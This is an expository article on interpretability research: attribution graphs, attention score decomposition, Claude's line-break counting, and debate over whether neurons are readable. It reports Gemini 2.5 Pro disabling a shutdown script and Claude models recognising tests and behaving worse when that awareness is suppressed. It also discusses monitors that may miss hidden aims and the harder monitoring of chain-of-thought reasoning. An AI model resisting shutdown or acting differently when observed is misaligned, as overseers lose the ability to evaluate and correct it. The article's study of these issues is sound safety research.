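Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs throughout their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin", and another that goes more directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model uses the intermediate step, at least for this prompt.

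### What the graphs leave out

The error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so the trace stops at them. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the error was 21.7%, even with three times as many features in total and 235 active per token. Sometimes the errors obscure everything of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware, almost all the points on the scrambled words were error terms.

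A graph can also have fewer steps than the model, because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers at once and can replace a chain of similar features. On an analogy about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into features in one layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits it.

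Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs against the original model by ablating features. A feature's influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating it had on other features. The same change had similar effects in the original model and the prompt-specific version one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the effects diverged over further layers as errors built up.

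*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about the choice of features. It compares transcoders with MLP layers that use only some of the model's own neurons. The transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as well, but a model built from them matched the original's predictions much less closely. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders beat neurons, but their neuron baseline simply set activations below a threshold to zero.

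Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When a graph works, a trained person can usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but follow-up experiments take additional time. Anthropic similarly estimates that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words. It says that both the method and the way people interpret its results must improve before anyone can apply it to the thousands of words in a modern model's chain of thought.

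The most serious omission for attention comes from holding the patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude continues with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that word, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question traces the answer "B" to the label "B" but leaves out how the model chose that label. In the terms of Elhage and colleagues, the graphs include the OV circuits and omit the QK circuits. The follow-up experiments also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why the heads attend where they do.

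### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so that they could write the stream at each position as a sum of features plus a constant and an error. Let $f_m$ be the features active at the query position $i$, with activations $\alpha_m$, and $g_n$ those at the key position $j$, with activations $\gamma_n$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

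$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,\,n} \alpha_m \gamma_n \left( f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_n \right) + \text{terms involving a constant or an error}$$

Bushnaq and colleagues reached a similar sum by splitting the weights into pieces. Here the weights stay whole and the activations are split.

Suppose three features are active on the second "Aunt" and three on "Sally". The activations are in brackets, and each entry in the table is the product of two activations and the weight between the features:

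| Query side, on "Aunt" | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | First name (3) | End of a sentence (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt or uncle (2) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A name comes next (1) | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Sadness (1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The 6, for instance, is 2 × 2 × 1.5. The entries sum to a score of 8.5, and most of that comes from matching an aunt with an aunt's name. If the only other token is "Tom", with a score of 3, the softmax gives "Sally" 99.6% of the attention. Without the feature for an aunt's name, the score of "Sally" drops to 2.5 and its share to 38%.

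The drop depends on the score for "Tom". If that score had been −3, "Sally" would still have 99.6% of the attention with a score of only 2.5. The sum explains only one score, but the attention depends on how that score compares with all the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute every position's terms, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that matter for this comparison.

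Three features on each side make nine pairs. With 235 on each side, the average number active in Claude's transcoder, one head would have 55,225 feature pairs for one pair of positions. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions that the causal mask allows, for a total of about 279 million feature pairs per head. A prompt of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs of positions. Doubling either the length of a prompt or the number of active features roughly quadruples the number of possible interactions.

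Nobody can read such a list in full, so researchers need to know which heads and positions to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph. For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$ in the next layer, with vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s a_t \left( v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s \right) A^h_{ts}$$

This would be impractical if the two features were many layers apart. At each layer in between, information can pass through any head or stay where it is in the stream. Ten heads per layer give 11³ = 1,331 routes through three layers and about 26 billion through ten. The researchers avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that no arrow passes through more than one head in succession. But they give up the linear steps through the MLP layers that transcoders provide, which makes those parts of the graph more specific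 to a single prompt.

### What the pairs revealed

For the second "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues found that the important heads combine two rules, attending to names in general and more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of these heads, Claude stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating.

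An earlier set of heads marks "Sally" as an aunt's name, which is the job of the previous-token head in the hand-written induction rule. The previous-token head matches only positions, whereas in Claude most of the attention score came from a match between "first name" features on "Sally" and features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the word before. So the model completes the pattern much as an induction head would, but its matching depends on what the words mean. Kamath and colleagues did not study the role of position here. Position must matter when a text mentions several people with titles, and with rotary encoding part of its effect would not be in the residual stream.

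On the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context requires a choice. Moving that feature to another option changed Claude's answer. In Chinchilla, the keys seemed to represent an option's place in the list. The two accounts come from different models and methods, so they needn't conflict. The origin of the "correct answer" feature is less clear, because error terms hide the inputs from other tokens.

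The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Claude is asked whether a banana is a particular colour, such as yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another set does so if they clash. Claude does not seem to work out the right colour and compare it with the one in the question. Changing "yellow" features to "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads distinguish "18 + 5 = 23" from "18 + 6 = 23", so they seem to check more than colours. It is not known how many kinds of claim they can check.

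### Making the pairs manageable

Changing the model is one way to reduce the number of interactions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further to make its attention sparse. On a prompt about the opposite of "large", five key–query pairs in late layers carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". The same analysis gave a much more complicated circuit for the model with ordinary attention. The sparse model's result agrees with a case that Kamath and colleagues traced in Claude, where heads combine an "opposite" feature in the query with features for adjectives in the keys. However, the extra training may have simplified the algorithm as well as made it visible, so the five pairs may not describe the original model.

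Other researchers build replacements for the attention layers without changing the model. Multitoken transcoders, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, give each feature its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. One feature can then capture a rule that several heads share, but the patterns still need explaining. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a sparse replacement with thousands of heads that each write in a single direction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines these heads with transcoders in attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model, so anyone can trace its attention. Kamath and colleagues had tried multitoken transcoders but preferred autoencoders on the residual stream, because errors in the replacements built up over the layers until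 error terms dominated the graphs.

Bushnaq and colleagues draw similar graphs for their 67-million-parameter model, using pieces of the weights instead of features. Arrows run from both key and value pieces at earlier positions to the output of an attention layer, so the graph can include a key's influence on where a head attends. The researchers weight each arrow by how necessary the source piece is, which removes pieces that are active but make no difference. But the arrows rely on gradients, so they can understate an influence when the softmax is nearly flat.

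A graph for a single prompt also cannot show what else a head does. Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role on the prompt being studied, but do not expect that to be its only role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head's behaviour across the whole range of text that a model reads.

### How Claude knows when to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) gives the most complete account of an attention algorithm in a commercial model. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a limited line width, which is common in training data. To predict where a line ends, the model has to determine whether the next word fits. Its input tokens are not labelled with their length in characters, and the prompt does not state the line width. Even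 so, on texts that the researchers wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model was placing line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

In the main example, the limit is 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with "also called". Adding the next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so Claude starts a new line. When the next word is "tin" instead, Claude keeps it on the same line.

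Claude represents the count along a twisting curve in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that together trace this curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with wider ranges for higher counts. Six dimensions capture 95% of the curve's variation. Yet a linear probe, which treats the count as a single number that grows along one direction, explains 98.5% of the variation in the count after the model's second layer, so a probe again detected information without revealing how the model represents it.

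The curve makes it possible for attention to compare the count with the width of the line. Suppose both were single numbers. A QK circuit could only multiply them, so a count of 42 would get a higher score on a line 100 characters wide than on one of 50, although the wider line is less than half full. Now put the count $i$ on a circle at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and the width $k$ at $2k$ degrees. If the QK circuit rotates the count forward by $2\epsilon$ degrees, the score is

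$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - \epsilon)\big)$$

The score is highest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain on the line, whatever the line's width. With $\epsilon = 8$, it peaks at 42 characters on a 50-character line and at 72 on an 80-character line.

Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but the model's "boundary heads" do something very similar. They attend from the current token to the previous line break, where the model stores the width of the line. In the residual stream, the directions for equal counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's QK circuit aligns each count almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Another randomly chosen head from the same layer had no such structure.

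A single boundary head can't distinguish every number of remaining characters. In the circle example, a head with an offset of 11 gives the same score when 5 characters remain as when 17 do, because both are 6 away from the peak. A second head with an offset of 20 gives them 0.87 and 0.99, so the two heads together distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues found the same ambiguity, between 5 and 17 characters, in one of Claude's heads. The model resolves it with sets of about three heads that have different offsets. Each head's output varies mainly along one line, and the sum of the outputs is a curve on which every number of remaining characters has its own position.

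The last step combines this curve with the length of the word the model is about to produce. Late in the model, the two quantities occupy nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a classifier using this boundary scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of its errors come from Claude predicting the wrong word.

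### Where the count comes from

Computing the count itself also takes many heads. Gurnee and colleagues focused on attention because it affects the count about four times as much as the MLP layers do. Five heads in the first layer already predict the count fairly well ($R^2 = 0.93$), and eleven heads across the first two layers predict it better ($R^2 = 0.97$).

Each of these heads uses the last line break as an attention sink, and the amount of attention the break receives indicates how long the line is so far. For the first few tokens of a line, the head attends only to the break. After that, its attention spreads to the recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so if a head attends only to the break for five tokens, its output there represents roughly 5 × 4 = 20 characters. If its attention can then spread over up to ten more tokens, having none left on the break means that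 the line is at least 15 tokens long, and its output represents 60 characters. The head adjusts this estimate when the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different points, so the sum of the heads' outputs gives a finer estimate than any single head.

### How good the evidence is

Gurnee and colleagues tested these steps by intervening on the model. Deleting the six dimensions that hold the count raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in those dimensions with another value changed whether Claude broke the line before "aluminum". Both experiments also worked for the number of characters remaining.

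They also tried to make the counting heads miscount. They noticed that some of these heads attend to "@@" in records of changes to computer code, where it can mark a sensible place to start counting. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the prediction of a line break was disrupted. Most of 180 other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or used as separators, and pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

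This is good evidence that the heads matter for the behaviour. It also shows that the simple description of the algorithm is incomplete, since a rule that counts characters from the last line break would ignore "@@". The experiments also test the steps one at a time, whereas causal scrubbing would replace all the permitted activations at once.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Claude combines the lengths of earlier lines into one width. It might take the longest, or an average that favours recent lines. They did not study how it handles uncertainty about the count, documents whose width changes, words of several tokens, or several plausible next words of different lengths. They relied on labelled features for the choice of the next word and have no geometric account of it.

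Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching, which failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for and had not expected the line width to be stored only at line breaks. They then used an attribution graph to find the right features. The scores of the attention heads turned out to depend on pairs of features, such as "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" with "the current count is 35–50". Ten features for the count and ten for the width would make 100 such pairs, but a single rotation describes them all. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity of an explanation that stops at the list of features. They avoided it here because they could calculate the true count for every token and plot the curve. For most concepts in a language model, nobody has a comparable scale to measure against.

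### The same skill in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the counting curve in models whose weights are public. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place:

| Model family | Accuracy on line breaks |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, small to XL | 12–20% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 36% |
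| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 64% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters and up | 61–68% |
| Gemma 2 | 71–78% |

Size alone does not explain the differences. GPT-2 XL has more than three times as many parameters as the 410-million-parameter Pythia model but did far worse. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more, especially how much text with fixed line widths the data contain.

The better models represent the position in the line along a smooth curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, three dimensions captured 97% of the variation in the average activations, and each feature was again active over a limited range of positions. The position was easiest to read between layers 3 and 18, depending on the model, which is later than in Claude.

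This supports the claim that counting on a curve is common, but the test is weaker than the original. Every line had the same 150-character limit, so a probe that recovers either the number of characters used or the number remaining also recovers the other. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the width. T-Tech's evidence is also correlational, and T-Tech did not look for boundary heads, so nobody yet knows whether these models compare the count with the width by rotating one curve onto the other.

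## Whether full recovery is a workable goal

Gurnee and colleagues could not fully explain line breaking, which is only one of the vast number of things a language model can do. Two companies whose researchers did much of the work on attention in large models have since stopped treating full recovery as their main aim. But researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, think the prospects have improved, because the neurons in MLP layers are easier to interpret than most of the field believed.

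### Why two laboratories lowered their aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer networks. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, writes that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

The team was disappointed with its own progress and that of others. Several of the obstacles it lists also affect research on attention. Superposition entangles features, sometimes across layers, and self-repair hides the effect of disabling a component. Models built to be interpretable, such as weight-sparse transformers, show no sign of becoming efficient enough to use at the frontier. Leading models also now write long chains of thought, hold long conversations and use tools. A circuit for one token explains one step of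 a process that may have thousands, and the model's attention heads can later attend to each token it writes.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it hoped would make any activation readable. It judged them by how closely they reconstructed activations with a given number of features, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. Larger autoencoders kept finding new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, so that error was not just noise. The team had also predicted that classifiers built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly wrong.

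Google DeepMind's researchers now start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for "this is an evaluation" from its activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which the researchers got by comparing a single pair of prompts, without needing to know how the model recognises a test.

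In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's chain of thought and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never looked at its activations.

The team admits that "in a strictly technical sense" it is giving up on complete reverse engineering. It does not ask others to stop, but describes the goal as one bet among several and says researchers should judge it by its results on tasks. In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that planning for impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change. Another, who had been sceptical of the field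 for years, thought the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. A complete account proved difficult to produce, and the team now favours research that could help with safety within 18 months, as well as studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

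Lindsey also gives a reason that partly conflicts with the Gemini example. Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the reasoning is in the text, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Looking inside models is therefore becoming more urgent, even though Anthropic now expects less progress toward complete explanations. The team also investigates incidents, such as attacks by AI systems on real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a much narrower question than how the whole model works.

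### Turning activations into words

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One of these tools, the Jacobian lens, produces a list of tokens that indicate which concepts an activation represents. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change to each number in an earlier vector would change each number in a later one. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer.

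Some positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines them with learned weights. In practice the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate quantities that models use in their reasoning.

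Averaging also removes an essential part of attention, its dependence on the text. Suppose a head copies a name from one position in half of all texts and ignores that position in the other half. The gradient through the head is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the average is 0.5. The lens can then show that the name tends to affect the output, but not what makes the head attend to it.

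Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions instead of lists of tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one to describe an activation $x$ in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

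$$x \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{verbaliser}\ }\; \text{text} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{reconstructor}\ }\; \hat{x} \approx x$$

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. If the text is "the user is a nurse from Leeds" and the reconstructor relies only on "nurse", the verbaliser could have made up "Leeds" without lowering its reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. This matters because, as *the pragmatic interpretability trap* points out, the verbaliser can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. That post also objects that nobody can trace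 a description back to a particular part of the activation.

Even a perfectly accurate description would not reveal the algorithm. In the name-copying task, a description of the last position might be "about to give the name Mary". This omits the chain of heads that led to the choice, and a different algorithm that also chose Mary could have the same description.

### The case that neurons are already readable

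The strongest recent argument for keeping the ambitious goal is about MLP neurons. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes neurons' apparent lack of interpretability to weak tools and fixable flaws in older models, not superposition.

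Some of the original evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural features, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. If superposition were a response to having too few neurons, smaller networks should instead mix more unrelated concepts.

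Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one pattern and extended to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

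These audits are preliminary, and Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too precisely. The figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one person might call a single theme and another might call three. The result has still attracted outside interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

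Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced what activates each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest.

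They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested how well another model could use the descriptions. With a description, the model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the reversible damage from switching the neuron off. Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

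An accuracy of 95% is less impressive for neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 1% of passages, and the model misclassifies about 5% of the passages that activate it and about 5% of those that don't. Among 10,000 passages, the model would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also pick out 495 that don't, so only about one in six of its picks would be right.

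*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons output rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

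Shone and Dunlap interpret outputs with the Jacobian lens, so their results depend on its accuracy. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

### Fewer neurons by share, more by number

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

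| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Goodfire tested also has a shared expert that processes every token, and the ablation didn't touch it. If we count the shared expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough, so the model is still sparse, but less sparse than we would conclude from the 7.8% figure.

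Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. If it sends only code to an expert, every neuron in that expert will look like a code neuron. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the same tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

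testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results came from. An explanation is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a simple standard, which is whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

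### What readable neurons reveal about attention

Patterns learned from the prompt are a particularly hard test because they depend heavily on attention. Attention-only models form induction heads even though they have no neurons to describe. The neurons studied by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap are all in MLP layers, so their results do not by themselves explain what determines which tokens a head attends to.

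Readable neurons could still help. Suppose neuron $m$ is active at position $i$ with strength $a_m$ and adds $a_m w_m$ to the residual stream, while neuron $n$ adds $b_n w_n$ at position $j$. The two together then contribute

$$a_m b_n\; w_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, w_n$$

to a later head's attention score, ignoring normalisation, position encoding and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. This has the same form as the sum that Kamath and colleagues used for features. If $w_m$ means "a title comes before this" and $w_n$ means "first name", a large product would be a readable reason for the head to attend from $i$ to $j$. The finding that a neuron's output keeps its meaning across layers is useful here, because the head may be many layers later.

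The main difficulty is the number of neuron pairs. With 286,000 neurons needed at each of two positions, a head near the end of the largest Gemma 3 model could have about 82 billion pairs for a single attention score. Using transcoder features instead would give far fewer pairs, but with a substantial error. The residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads, so the problem repeats at every layer.

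### Do large models contain short algorithms?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspect that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They think most successes in interpretability came from the legible part. The work on arithmetic fits this view. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that use a compact scheme for addition, but could not explain how later layers turn the result into a month.

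Cammarata's results weaken one argument for the messy tail, because neurons that looked like arbitrary mixtures may have coherent functions. But a network can have readable neurons without having a short algorithm. Each line of a telephone directory is easy to read, but no rule shorter than the directory produces the numbers. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. If 2% to 4% of these were unexplained, as in Qwen3-32B, that would be between 53,000 and 107,000 poles. The evidence so far favours short algorithms for some skills, such as line breaking, but does not show that a whole language model has one.

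### Do explanations of parts add up?

The researchers switched off 92.2% of activations in the same pass, which tested the effect on the whole model. The test shows that weak activations matter little, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions of the strong ones are good enough to replace them. The 73% figure measures how well a description replaces one neuron. Replacing every neuron this way could cause errors to build up from layer to layer, as they did with transcoders.

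Correct descriptions of single neurons can also miss what the neurons do together. "Active for odd answers" might accurately describe one of the 28 addition neurons, but the method of addition is visible only across all 28. Tigges and colleagues try to address this by tracing the circuits around each neuron. In attention, Bushnaq and colleagues had to combine several heads to find the rule for attending to recent tokens.

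### Can AI agents do the work?

Describing 1.3 million neurons at one minute each would take a person about two and a half years without a break, while a thousand AI agents working at the same speed would need less than a day. This large change since 2023 is one reason Cammarata is optimistic about studying networks directly. Google DeepMind also counts the use of agents for routine investigations among the field's successes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents natural language autoencoders and tested them on a benchmark in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the data that made the model misaligned.

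More labour alone won't make attention understandable, though. At the same speed, a thousand agents would need about 156 years to check the 82 billion neuron pairs behind one attention score. They would need either a way to choose which pairs to examine or a more compact description, such as the rotation that replaced pairs of features in the line-breaking study.

Researchers also need to know when an agent is right. Its claims about planted goals and neuron activations are easy to check. A proposed algorithm is harder to check because several algorithms may fit the same data, and because the agent may recall a famous circuit from its training instead of finding it in the model, as GPT-5 did with name-copying. Mehta and colleagues' agents wrote readable weights for algorithms such as sorting, but they chose the algorithms themselves, whereas an agent studying a trained model has to discover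 an algorithm that nobody wrote.

### Is partial understanding enough for safety?

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is good evidence that researchers can find a serious problem with very little understanding of the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) adds several examples of useful results from open models, none of which required a full account of the model. Neurons chosen from their descriptions, their outputs and the texts that activated them most detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering behaviour with them worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead.

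But the same audit also shows that partial understanding can leave a result in doubt. The vector that suppressed awareness of being tested might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and so have caused some of the 8% instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's researchers do not believe this happened, but they think it is important to check. Someone who knew how the model recognises tests, and what else the vector affects, could settle the question directly.

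Showing that a problem is absent is even harder. If a monitor detects nothing, the model may have no hidden aim, or the monitor may have missed the heads and neurons that carry one. Complete recovery would in principle distinguish these cases, which is much of its appeal. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the critic who mentioned Newton and Darwin argued that work without a principled basis relies on luck, and preferred approaches that would let people know in advance that they had succeeded. Another participant did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought that a collection of partial methods could still greatly reduce the risk.
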